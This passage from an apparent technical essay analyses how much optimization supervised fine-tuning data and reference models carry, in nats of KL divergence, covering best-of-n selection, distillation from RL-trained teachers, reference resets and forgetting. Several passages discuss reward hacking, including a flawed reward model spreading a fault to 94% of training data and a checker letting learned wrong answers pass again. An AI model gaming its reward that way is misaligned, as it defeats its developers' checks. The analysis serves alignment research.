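Some of the student's change during fine-tuning is unrelated to the score. SFT data has a typical length, layout and tone, and the student learns these too, as the Blocksworld model did when it trained on unselected attempts.

The selection nats calculated in the previous sections measure how strongly the data favours high-scoring responses. For these reasons, they don't bound the student's KL from π0 in either direction. A student that fits the data loosely can end up closer to π0 than the data is, and one that memorizes examples or adopts a new style can end up much further away.

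### How much of a correctness filter one model absorbed

Chaudhry's comparison, described earlier, includes accuracy on 300 new problems, which gives some idea of how much selection a student absorbs. The untrained model answered 67.3% of them correctly with greedy decoding. After one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, accuracy was 65.9–69.6%, depending on the training prompts. GRPO raised it to 74.3–78.8%.

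| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of random samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round | 65.9–69.6% | 51.2–54.4% |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 74.3–78.8% | 70.1–77.1% |
| GRPO, rewarded only for format | 63.7% | 60.3% |

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since Chaudhry tried nine combinations of fine-tuning settings on each set of prompts and only one recipe for GRPO. Fine-tuning did raise sampled accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but this may not mean the models got better at arithmetic. The fine-tuned models hit the length limit less often and stated an explicit final answer in 82–85% of samples, up from 77%. A GRPO run that rewarded any explicit answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy more than fine-tuning did, to 60.3%, but its greedy accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's.

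These changes can be expressed in nats. A model that is always right is at least 0.86 nats from one that is right 42.5% of the time. Raising accuracy to 54.4% takes at least 0.03 nats, the format-only run's improvement takes at least 0.06, and GRPO's takes at least 0.16 to 0.25. The models certainly moved further in other respects. But the filter had applied at least 1.06 nats to the responses in the mixed training set, counting every prompt equally, and very little of that showed up as higher accuracy on new problems.

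GRPO's advantage came mostly from hard problems. With greedy decoding, the untrained model solved 29% of these, the fine-tuned models 23–30%, and the GRPO models 41–58%. But when given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98, slightly more than the GRPO models, so GRPO did not make more problems solvable. Reinforcement learning mainly made rare successes common, and imitating selected samples should do the same.

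Fine-tuning fell short of GRPO partly because it used samples from the untrained model only, while GRPO drew fresh ones at each of its 300 steps. Le Roux and colleagues point out that training on successes alone keeps a model close to the model that generated the samples, which limits its progress until someone draws new ones. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh samples each time, greedy accuracy reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO also learns from failures, and easy prompts made up a smaller share of its training data.

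The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters. Chaudhry notes that other researchers found filtered fine-tuning close to GRPO when they drew new samples at every iteration. A single round of filtering may therefore add much less optimization to a reference model than its acceptance rate would imply, though many rounds can add a lot.

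### Samples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning

So far the sampled model has been the student itself or a similar model. Many developers now take SFT data from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage, for example, the developers sampled responses from a checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning, filtered them, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the responses they kept.

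When the samples come from a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning, the acceptance rate misses most of the shift. The divergence of the selected data from π0 splits into two terms, as it did for human demonstrations, with the teacher in place of the human writers. The best-of-n and filter formulas give only the term for selection. The other term measures all the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher, averaged over the selected samples.

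Suppose π0 produces some fault once in a million responses, and reinforcement learning against a flawed reward model raises the rate to one in two. A developer draws four responses from this teacher and keeps the one that scores highest under the same reward model, which scores faulty responses higher. The fault then appears in 94% of the data. The best-of-4 step accounts for at most 0.64 nats and can make any response at most four times as likely. Relative to π0, however, the fault is about 940,000 times as likely, and the data is at least 12.7 nats from π0. A student trained on this data can inherit the whole shift, even if it starts from π0 and is never trained with reinforcement learning.

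A better-trained teacher also makes the filter look weaker. Chaudhry's untrained model passed the correctness check on 42.5% of its test samples, so keeping only the correct ones would apply 0.86 nats. The best GRPO models passed 77.1% of the time, so the same filter would apply only 0.26 nats. The filtered samples are equally correct in both cases, but reinforcement learning has already done most of the selection in the second.

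Several reports from 2026 describe a more elaborate version with one specialist per domain. *MintAct* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train four specialists, one each for operating phones, desktop computers and websites, and one for using visual tools. Each specialist attempts the tasks from its area's SFT set, and another model judges the attempts. The successful ones, about 90,000, become SFT data for a single agent that covers all four areas, with each area supplying a quarter of the training mix. Most tasks get only one attempt, so a formula based on n alone would give zero nats, even though every example comes from a model that reinforcement learning has already changed.

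*Turing LLM Post-Training* and *SAIL* (2026), a report on models for scientific work, also train specialists from a shared SFT checkpoint. The Turing developers train four with reinforcement learning, while the SAIL developers use further SFT, reinforcement learning or both. In each project, the specialists then serve as teachers for one combined model.

The teacher may also come from another developer. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) mentions an SFT set that other researchers built from the responses of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. A developer who uses such data has no record of the teacher's rewards or KL penalty, and usually cannot measure how far the teacher moved from its own pretrained model. The paper's own SFT data contains fixed numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so, as the paper notes, it no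 longer follows the distribution of the model that generated it. This means the step from teacher to data set has no simple acceptance rate either.

Pretraining data can also include text from other developers' models. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a 102-billion-parameter Korean and English model on data that was up to 64% synthetic in later phases, with all the synthetic text coming from open models. If those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, some of its effect may already be present in π0.

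Inheritance is not always complete, because the student may fit the data loosely for the reasons above. Nor is it always harmful, because a filter that detects the teacher's faults can remove them, bringing the data closer to π0. This works only if the filter's errors differ from those of the reward that trained the teacher. If the same checker supplied the reward and filtered the samples, any wrong answer that the teacher learned to get past it will pass again.

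Some developers restart training to prevent shifts from accumulating. In *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, every SFT round starts from the same base checkpoint to avoid "potential optimization drift" and trains on all the verified attempts collected so far. Restarting discards the changes earlier rounds made to the model's parameters, but the new model still learns the effects of selection from the accumulated data.

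## Adding the uncounted optimization to the counted budget

Adding the reference model's KL divergence from the pretrained model to the final policy's divergence from the reference model usually gives the wrong total KL budget, because KL divergences are not generally additive. When both stages use the same proxy, the sum is too low.

### Splitting the total

The split used earlier for human demonstrations also works with the reference model in the middle. Writing π/π0 as (π/πref) · (πref/π0), taking logarithms and averaging over the final policy's responses gives

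KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖πref) + E_π[ln(πref/π0)],

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The first term on the right is the counted KL, and the second is the part that the KL budget leaves out. The split is exact however the developers trained the models, as long as every response the final policy can write has some probability under the other two.

The second term resembles KL(πref‖π0), but it averages over the final policy's responses instead of the reference model's. In the two-summary example, the pretrained model writes the fuller summary 10% of the time. Suppose selection raises this to 50% in the reference model, which makes KL(πref‖π0) 0.51 nats. Suppose the final policy then writes the fuller summary every time. The reference model had already made that summary five times as likely, so the uncounted term is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The counted KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the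 total is 2.30. Adding KL(πref‖π0) to the counted KL would give only 1.20.

The uncounted term can also be negative. If later training brings the fuller summary back down to 10%, the final policy is identical to the pretrained model, so the total is zero. The counted KL is still 0.37 nats, because undoing the earlier selection moved the policy away from the reference model. The uncounted term is therefore −0.37 nats.

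For a real SFT model, this term also includes changes that have nothing to do with selection. A second model, πplain, trained on unselected responses to the same prompts, would separate the two:

E_π[ln(πref/π0)] = E_π[ln(πref/πplain)] + E_π[ln(πplain/π0)].

Only the first part reflects selection. The calculations below assume that πref and π0 differ only because of selection, so the second part is zero.

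### Best-of-16 twice

Suppose a developer draws 16 responses per prompt from π0, keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and trains πref to reproduce the distribution of winners exactly. The developer then produces the final policy by best-of-16 sampling from πref with the same proxy. Each of those 16 candidates is the best of 16 draws from π0, so the winner is the best of 256.

The counted KL is 1.84 nats, the figure for best-of-16. The total is 4.55 nats, the figure for best-of-256, so 2.71 nats are uncounted. KL(πref‖π0) is also 1.84 nats, and adding it to the counted KL gives 3.67 nats (summed before rounding), which is 0.88 nats below the total.

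The gap arises because the log-ratio is averaged over different responses. The first selection multiplied the probability of a response at quantile u of the pretrained model's output by 16·u^15, so the log-ratio is ln 16 + 15 ln u. Over the reference model's responses, ln u averages −1/16, and the log-ratio averages ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84. Over the final policy's responses, ln u averages −1/256, and the log-ratio averages ln 16 − 15/256, or 2.71. The second average is higher because nearly all of the final policy's responses come from the very top of the range, where the first selection had raised probabilities by close to the maximum factor of 16.

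For best-of-m followed by best-of-n with the same finely graded proxy, the uncounted term is

ln m − (m−1)/(m·n).

| Second stage, after a first stage of best-of-16 | Counted (nats) | Uncounted (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 2.54 | 3.17 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 2.71 | 4.55 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 2.76 | 5.93 |

The uncounted term rises quickly and then levels off. Even best-of-4 in the second stage brings it to more than 90% of its limit, ln 16.

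### A general upper bound

That limit follows from a bound that holds for any method of later training. Suppose πref never gives a response more than M times the probability that π0 gives it. Then ln(πref/π0) is at most ln M for every response, and so is its average over any set of responses, including the final policy's. Therefore

KL(π‖π0) ≤ KL(π‖πref) + ln M.

Best-of-16 has M = 16, so the bound in the example is 1.84 + 2.77 = 4.61 nats, just above the true total of 4.55. Kurri, Kosut and Sankar (2022) show in *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* that if M is the largest ratio that occurs, no constant smaller than ln M works for every final policy. For a policy that always writes the response with that ratio, the total KL exceeds the counted KL by exactly ln M.

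If πref perfectly reproduces a pass-or-fail filter with acceptance rate a, the bound is exact, because every accepted response has the same density ratio, 1/a. Giving any probability to a rejected response would make the final policy's counted KL infinite, so the uncounted term is −ln a regardless of later training.

The bound is much less useful for a real fine-tuned model, because small changes in each token's probability can multiply into a huge ratio for the whole response. If fine-tuning raised the probability of every token in even one 200-token response by 10%, ln M would be at least 19 nats.

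*Shifted Composition III* (2024), a paper on the mathematics of sampling algorithms, includes an alternative that doesn't require a largest ratio. In the present notation it is

KL(π‖π0) ≤ 2·KL(π‖πref) + ln[1 + χ²(πref‖π0)],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (πref/π0 − 1)² over the pretrained model's responses. It belongs to a family of weak triangle inequalities for Rényi divergences, one of which *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) derives from Hölder's inequality. For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds χ² by (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is 7.26 for n = 16 and makes the last term 2.11 nats. The bound on the total is then 5.78 nats, looser than 4.61 because it doubles the counted KL. It beats the ln M bound only when the counted KL is below about 0.66 nats or when M is very large.

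### How far the two proxies agree

Selection for the SFT data and later training often use different scores. To see how much their agreement matters, suppose two scores, r₁ and r₂, are jointly normal over the pretrained model's responses, each with standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. The first stage multiplies probabilities by exp(a·r₁), and the second multiplies them again by exp(b·r₂). Optimal KL-penalized training takes this form, called exponential tilting, with b = 1/β.

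Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean but leaves its variances and correlations alone, and the KL divergence is half the variance of the exponent. The reference model is therefore K₁ = a²/2 nats from π0, and the counted KL is K₂ = b²/2. The two stages together multiply probabilities by exp(a·r₁ + b·r₂), and half the variance of that exponent is (a² + b² + 2ρab)/2. Hence

KL(π‖π0) = K₁ + K₂ + 2ρ·√(K₁·K₂).

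The uncounted term is K₁ + 2ρ·√(K₁·K₂). When the two stages' scores are unrelated (ρ = 0), this term equals K₁, the reference model's own divergence, and the simple sum K₁ + K₂ is correct. When the stages are equal (K₁ = K₂), the total is twice the simple sum if the scores are identical (ρ = 1) and zero if they are opposite (ρ = −1), because the second stage then exactly cancels the first.

Best-of-n follows a different rule, even when each stage has the same KL on its own. The table gives the total when each stage has a KL of 1.84 nats on its own, so the counted KL is 1.84 nats in every case.

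| Relation between the two proxies | Total with exponential tilting and normal scores (nats) | Total with best-of-16 in each stage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 7.34 | 4.55 |
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Opposite (ρ = −1) | 0 | 1.44 |

With identical proxies, tilting raises the average score by 1.92 standard deviations in each stage, because the spread of scores stays the same. Best-of-16 raises it by 1.77 standard deviations the first time and only about 1.06 the second, because the winners of the first stage have similar scores and selecting among them gains less. The ln M bound also caps the uncounted term after best-of-16 at 2.77 nats, whatever method the developer uses next, while tilting has no such cap when scores are unbounded.

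Opposite proxies don't cancel under best-of-n either. If the first stage keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses and the second keeps the lowest-scoring of 16 from the resulting model, the uncounted term is −0.40 nats and the total is 1.44 nats. More than half of the final responses still score above the 80th percentile of the pretrained model's output. The reference model almost never produces a response that scores below the pretrained model's median, so 16 draws rarely include one that would undo the first selection.

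With ρ = 1, the correlation formula has the same form as a known worst case for small divergences. In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the maximum divergence between the first and last of three normal distributions when the divergence of each step is fixed. For small divergences, the maximum is approximately K₁ + K₂ + 2√(K₁·K₂). For larger ones it grows much faster, and two steps of 1.84 nats can produce a total of 19.1 nats. Reaching that total requires each step to multiply the distribution's variance by about 6.5. Training towards a high score normally narrows a model's output, so this extreme is a poor guide to how an SFT model and a later policy would behave.

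In practice ρ is rarely known. It also has to hold for the highest-scoring responses, where two reward models may disagree even if they agree on ordinary text. But if a developer filters SFT data with a reward model and then trains against the same one, ρ is 1, and the simple sum should understate the total.

### Many rounds

Repeated rounds make the error larger. The six exact rounds of best-of-10 described earlier end 12.8 nats from the original model, but adding the rounds at 1.40 nats each gives only 8.4. The sum is too low because the best-of-n formula subtracts almost one nat from ln n, and adding the rounds applies that subtraction six times instead of once. If the fifth round's model is the reference for the sixth, the counted KL is 1.40 nats and the other 11.4 are uncounted. By the ln M bound, a developer who takes the sixth round's model as the reference and then spends another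 10 nats could end up as far as 23.8 nats from the original model.

An experiment in *BOND* supports the idea that small rounds accumulate in this way. On a news summarization task, *BOND* trained some models to imitate a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target, and others to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 from an anchor updated every 1,000 steps. Rewards levelled off for the single targets, soonest for the smallest n, but kept rising for the repeated ones. At a given reward, both kinds of training had essentially the same KL from the original reference model.

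Several things reduce the total in practice, including retraining the reward model between rounds. Suppose each round's score is the sum of true quality and an error, all normally distributed, and that retraining makes each error independent of the earlier ones. After six equal rounds of tilting, the training has pushed quality up six times but each error only once. With one fixed reward model, it would have pushed the same error up six times. Retraining can therefore prevent errors from accumulating even though the total KL continues to grow. The benefit is smaller if successive reward models share raters, guidelines or a base model, because some of their errors will persist.

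Ties cap the total, as they do in a single round. If a checker passes 10% of the pretrained model's responses, two rounds of best-of-16 total 2.30 nats rather than 4.55, and only 0.20 of those 2.30 nats are counted. A limited choice of responses also caps the total. If the best-scoring response to a prompt has a probability of one in 100,000, six rounds of best-of-10 select it almost every time, and the total levels off at 11.5 nats.

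The effect of imperfect distillation depends on how the student falls short. If a student trained on best-of-16 winners behaves like best-of-4, a second stage of best-of-16 leads to best-of-64. The total is then 3.17 nats, of which 1.34 are uncounted. If the student instead writes a perfect best-of-16 response half of the time and an ordinary pretrained response the other half, it is only 0.50 nats from π0. But after a second stage of best-of-16, the uncounted term is about 2.0 nats, because selection by the proxy favors responses from the better half. Even when the measured divergence between πref and π0 is small, earlier selection can therefore contribute much more to the total after later training with the same proxy.

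### Reference models that change during training

Some developers replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy during reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the KL penalty can come to dominate the loss as training progresses, which shrinks the policy updates. Resetting the reference model returns the penalty to zero and lets the policy keep improving.

Each reset turns counted optimization into uncounted optimization. In the two-summary example with β = 0.455, the first stage raises the share of fuller summaries from 10% to 50%. If the 50% policy becomes the new reference and training continues with the same reward and the same β, the share reaches 90%. The penalty measures only 0.37 nats, but the policy is 1.76 nats from the original reference model, the same distance it would have reached with half the β from the start.

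Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it matches the rule for repeated human choices. With a fixed proxy, k stages that each reach their optimum produce the same policy as one stage with a penalty of β/k measured from the first reference. In the normal model above, k stages of K nats each add up to k²·K nats.

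Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show that two runs with the same theoretical optimum can have different outcomes. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. They compared a run with resets and β = 0.3 to a run without resets and β = 0.06, whose optima should match after about five stages. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was considerably higher with resets. No fixed β without resets did as well. They attribute the difference to the long stages, during which training settles into flatter regions where small changes to the model barely alter the reward. The rule for resets therefore describes the amount of optimization well but gives little information about how much of it is harmful.

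*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and resetting the reference model to the latest policy every 400 steps. By the end, the penalty measured only the change since step 10,000, the last of 26 intervals. Its coefficient was only 0.001, so it probably never restrained the policy much. The reward came from rule-based checks of correctness and format, so the ceiling from ties applies to the selection. The model could still drift in ways that the checks did not score.

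The main DeepSeek-R1 model had the same 400-step resets in its first stage of reinforcement learning. A second stage followed the SFT on filtered samples described earlier. For reasoning tasks, this stage used rule-based rewards like R1-Zero's. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the stage because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This directly limits how long the model trains on that proxy, and resetting the reference model does not change the limit.

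A moving average is a smoother form of reset. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace the fixed reference with an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters:

θ_avg ← η·θ_avg + (1−η)·θ.

They analyse the lag between the policy and this average, assuming that the gradient and the local curvature of the KL divergence change very slowly. Under a steady push from the reward, the lag in each direction settles at

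α·g / (1 − η + α·β·λ),

where α is the learning rate, g is the push in that direction and λ is the curvature. The lag is stable as long as α·β·λ stays below 1 + η in every direction. Once it settles, the penalty stops growing, but the policy and its average continue to move together at (1−η) times the lag per step.

With η = 0.98, the policy after 500 steps is at least ten times as far from its starting point as from the moving average. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so a steady reading of 0.01 nats from the moving average would correspond to about 1 nat from the start. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far it gets from the start. *BOND* shows the same pattern in experiments on Gemma 2B, where a stronger penalty towards the moving anchor made the policy leave the original reference model more slowly and improved the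 trade-off between reward and KL.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, measured both quantities with a different kind of moving constraint. A copy of the original model makes minimal corrections to each of the policy's responses, and the policy trains towards the corrected versions. On dialogue and coding tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy's distance from these corrected responses stayed low and stable while its KL from the original model rose steadily. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the KL from the original model levelled off early. With no constraint, reward eventually collapsed. The moving constraint kept the output coherent, so a low distance from the corrected responses was a sign of local stability, but it didn't show how far the policy had moved from the original model.

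### What remains guaranteed

A mathematical guarantee stated relative to πref stays true, however much optimization went into πref. For example, Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses to bound gains in reward, implies that any average value between 0 and 1 can change by at most

√(KL/2).

If the reference model shows some fault in 30% of its responses and the counted KL is 0.02 nats, the final policy shows it in at most 40%. This bound holds even if selection had already raised the rate from 1% to 30%, but it doesn't cover that earlier increase.

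Limits on how much a rate can change add across stages, unlike KL divergences. If the reference model is K₁ nats from the pretrained model and the counted KL is K₂, the rate changes by at most √(K₁/2) + √(K₂/2) over both stages, so the reference model's separate divergence is the right quantity to use here. Known selection methods have tighter limits. Under Pinsker's inequality, best-of-4 can change a rate by up to 56 percentage points, while Mroueh's direct bound lowers this to 47.

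Mroueh's bound on reward has the same limitation. In the example that applies best-of-16 twice with normally distributed scores, the bound limits the second stage's gain in average proxy score to 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.06. But the final policy's average score is 2.83 standard deviations above the pretrained model's. Someone who treated πref as unoptimized would conclude that such a high score was impossible with a KL of 1.84 nats.

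For rare faults, the difference depends on how much selection came first. With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million fault can rise to about 10% at worst. If one exact round of best-of-16 had first made the fault 16 times as common, the worst case would be only about 12%. But six rounds of best-of-10 with a proxy that favours the fault can raise it to 63% in the reference model itself, before later training has used any of the budget.

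Developers also rely on a small KL divergence to protect existing abilities. Beirami and colleagues describe a small divergence as desirable because it implies that the reference model's capabilities are largely preserved. That reasoning applies to whatever πref can still do, but a small divergence does not protect abilities or styles that selection had already removed from πref.

The main argument for a KL budget is that the reward model is reliable near its training data. This argument can still hold when earlier selection shaped πref. If the data came from πref and people labelled it afresh, it is sensible to measure KL from πref. The argument fails when the reward model shares errors with the earlier selection, because its scores are then too high even where the counted KL is zero.

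## Measured distances between pretrained and fine-tuned models

Choosing the best of 4 to 64 responses moves the training data 0.6 to 3.2 nats from the model that generated the responses. The measured distance between a whole model before and after SFT is often tens or hundreds of nats per response. Most of that distance is unrelated to the proxy, so it is a poor estimate of the uncounted optimization.

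### What the number depends on

Researchers can measure KL in either direction. The KL in a KL budget is averaged over the trained model's responses, so the comparable figure for a reference model is KL(πref‖π0). Research on forgetting often uses KL(π0‖πref) instead.

The two directions of KL divergence can differ widely, as they can with best-of-n sampling. If SFT raises the share of fuller summaries from 10% to 99.99%, KL(πref‖π0) is 2.30 nats, but KL(π0‖πref) is 7.96 nats and keeps growing as the share of barer summaries approaches zero. KL(π0‖πref) is infinite for a model that perfectly imitates a pass-or-fail filter.

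Researchers may also report KL per token or per response. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the per-token KLs, as long as the preceding text comes from the model whose responses are being averaged. An average of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens is therefore 10 nats, which is OpenAI's rough figure for an entire run of reinforcement learning. A per-token average hides changes in length. If SFT makes responses three times as long and the average stays the same, the KL per response triples.

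Chat templates complicate comparisons with a pretrained model. A template wraps the prompt in markers that show who is speaking, and the SFT model learns to end its response with another marker. The pretrained model may never have seen any of these markers. If it gives the end marker a probability of one in a million, that marker alone adds about 13.8 nats to the measured distance for every response. Researchers can instead give the pretrained model a plain prompt and leave the end marker out of the sum, but then the two models are responding to different inputs. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researchers made to interpret a published distance.

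The measured distance also depends on sampling settings, because many developers discard unlikely tokens and KL becomes infinite if one model keeps a token that the other discards. Partly for this reason, Meng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any token. Unlike KL, this divergence cannot be summed over tokens to give the value for a whole response, so their results cannot be converted into nats of a KL budget.

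### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, using SFT for one version and reinforcement learning for another. For SFT, a larger model wrote solutions and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

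On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the KL between the trained and pretrained models was 0.372 after SFT and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019. (The SFT figures are for a version trained on solutions that the larger model wrote with its thinking mode turned off.)

Huan and colleagues don't state the direction of the KL divergence or its unit. They compare next-token distributions, so the figures are probably averages in nats per token. If so, a 500-token response on MATH-500 would have a KL of 186 nats after SFT and 42 after reinforcement learning. A response of the same length on IFEval would have a KL of about 142 nats after SFT and 10 after reinforcement learning.

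Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) list larger numbers in *Retaining by Doing*. They also give no unit, but the numbers are almost certainly totals per response. They started from two small instruction-trained models, so their distances exclude any change between pretraining and that point. They trained each model in three ways. In "Self-SFT", the model answered every prompt five times and then trained on all its own correct answers. In ordinary SFT, it trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The third method was GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

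Besides IFEval, the tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Countdown, in which the model must write an equation that reaches a target number. The table gives KL(original‖trained), estimated from 100 test examples per task.

| Original model | Task | Self-SFT | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IFEval | 52.4 | 61.1 | 2.6 |
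| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MMLU | 39.3 | 48.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Countdown | 796.7 | 1,254.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.0 | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 896.1 | 846.6 | 34.9 |

The Self-SFT column is the most useful for estimating the effect of selection, because each model trained only on its own responses, with the failures removed, and had no teacher's style to copy. Even so, the models moved 25 and 52 nats on IFEval.

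Better accuracy explains very little of the Self-SFT distance. Raising a model's pass rate from 50% to 95%, for example, requires only 0.83 nats in the direction Chen and colleagues measured. GRPO optimized the same test of correctness, generally reached similar or higher accuracy than SFT did, and moved the models 1.5 and 2.6 nats. The rest of the Self-SFT distance probably comes from fitting particular responses too closely. The Self-SFT runs made two passes through the data at a fairly high learning rate, and Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate caused less forgetting but also less improvement on the task.

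Meng and colleagues examined where in a response the changes occur. They compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with one SFT model and two models trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems. The SFT model was trained for five epochs on 42,000 examples from a data set distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

After reinforcement learning, the next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one model and more than 98% in the other. The SFT model diverged at many more positions, throughout the response. It also more often favoured tokens that were improbable under the pretrained model.

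The content of the SFT data also affects the distance, even when nobody selects responses by quality. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five pretrained Llama models on factual questions. They sorted the facts by how often the pretrained model already completed them correctly. As the number of training examples grew, the KL divergence from the pretrained model first fell and then rose sharply, especially when the pretrained model barely knew the facts.

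With 1,920 training examples, Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% on test questions when the examples were facts it had never completed correctly before training, and 57.5% when they were facts it had completed correctly 25–50% of the time. All the training answers were correct, so the difference came from how new the facts were to the model.

Ye and colleagues' KL covers only part of each next-token distribution. They noticed that the pretrained model gives high probability to common filler words where the fine-tuned model gives an answer. They therefore take the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and rescale both models' probabilities over those ten before calculating the KL. If those tokens have a total probability of 10% in the pretrained model and 100% in the fine-tuned one, the full KL at that position is 2.30 nats higher than the rescaled KL. The rescaled KL leaves out much of the change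 involved in learning to answer directly, and it cannot be converted into nats per response.

None of these studies gives the KL between a pretrained model and its SFT model in nats per response. The conversion from Huan and colleagues comes closest, but it depends on an assumed unit and length.

### KL and forgetting

Several of these researchers measured KL to explain why fine-tuned models lose older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared how much each version's scores fell on unrelated benchmarks with its KL(original‖trained) on the new task. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

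Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy on the new task with a lower KL divergence than SFT, even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues plot these language models' KL values but do not list them. Their model, like those of Chen and colleagues, had already been instruction-tuned.

They also built an experiment small enough to run to completion many times. They first trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%.

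This experiment shows how training data can add KL without improving the score. In one SFT set, the label for every even digit was 0. Suppose that, given an even digit, the original network outputs an even label 90% of the time, spread equally over the five even labels. Always outputting an even label, with the same equal spread, requires 0.11 nats of KL(trained‖original). Always outputting 0 requires 1.71 nats. Both trained networks would be perfectly accurate, so the extra 1.61 nats (calculated before rounding) come from an arbitrary choice of label. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose correct labels that kept the KL as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

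SFT does not have to move a model far. In a language-model test, reinforcing only correct answers freshly sampled from the current model reached the same accuracy as ordinary SFT with much less KL divergence. Chen and colleagues found that collecting new samples before each pass through the data largely prevented forgetting, although they report no KL for those runs. A reference model trained over many rounds on its own fresh samples could therefore be closer to π0 than one trained once on a teacher's answers, even if the rounds applied more selection.

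The link to forgetting is weaker in other experiments. Across the models in the table above, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. On MMLU, the Llama model moved less under Self-SFT than under SFT on a larger model's answers, but lost more accuracy on other tasks (34.6 percentage points, compared with 28.9). Total KL is still a reasonable measure for studying forgetting, since any large change might disrupt an older ability, whether or not it raises the proxy score.

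### Why the total overstates optimization towards the proxy

Changes in format, tone, language and stopping behaviour all add KL, even if the answers are no better than before. Suppose the pretrained model opens its answer with a particular stock phrase once in 1,000 responses, and stops cleanly after answering 5% of the time. An SFT model that always does both is at least ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats, from the pretrained model, which is about the same as OpenAI's figure for reinforcement learning.

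In an example from Huan and colleagues, the SFT model and the model trained by reinforcement learning both correctly solved a mathematics problem about the weights of imaginary creatures. In the SFT model's response, 390 tokens had a different rank in the pretrained model, compared with 15 in the reinforcement learning model's response. Many of the 390 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", because the SFT model had learned a style of repeatedly doubting its work. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model used the same style and produced a loop of more than 3,000 repetitive tokens.

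Even in reinforcement learning, much of the change to the model may be unnecessary for a higher reward. Meng and colleagues found that the trained and pretrained models diverged most near the start of responses and slightly more again near the end, which they link partly to formatting and stopping. They also had the pretrained model write solutions, but drew a token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. About 12% of tokens were drawn this way, and about two-thirds of those differed from the pretrained model's own choice. Accuracy rose from 8% to more than 44%, roughly the trained model's level.

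### The KL between score distributions

Two narrower measures, which don't come from the studies above, use only the proxy's scores. They require only samples from two models and the reward model that later training will use. The best baseline is πplain, the hypothetical model from the previous section that learns from unselected responses to the same prompts.

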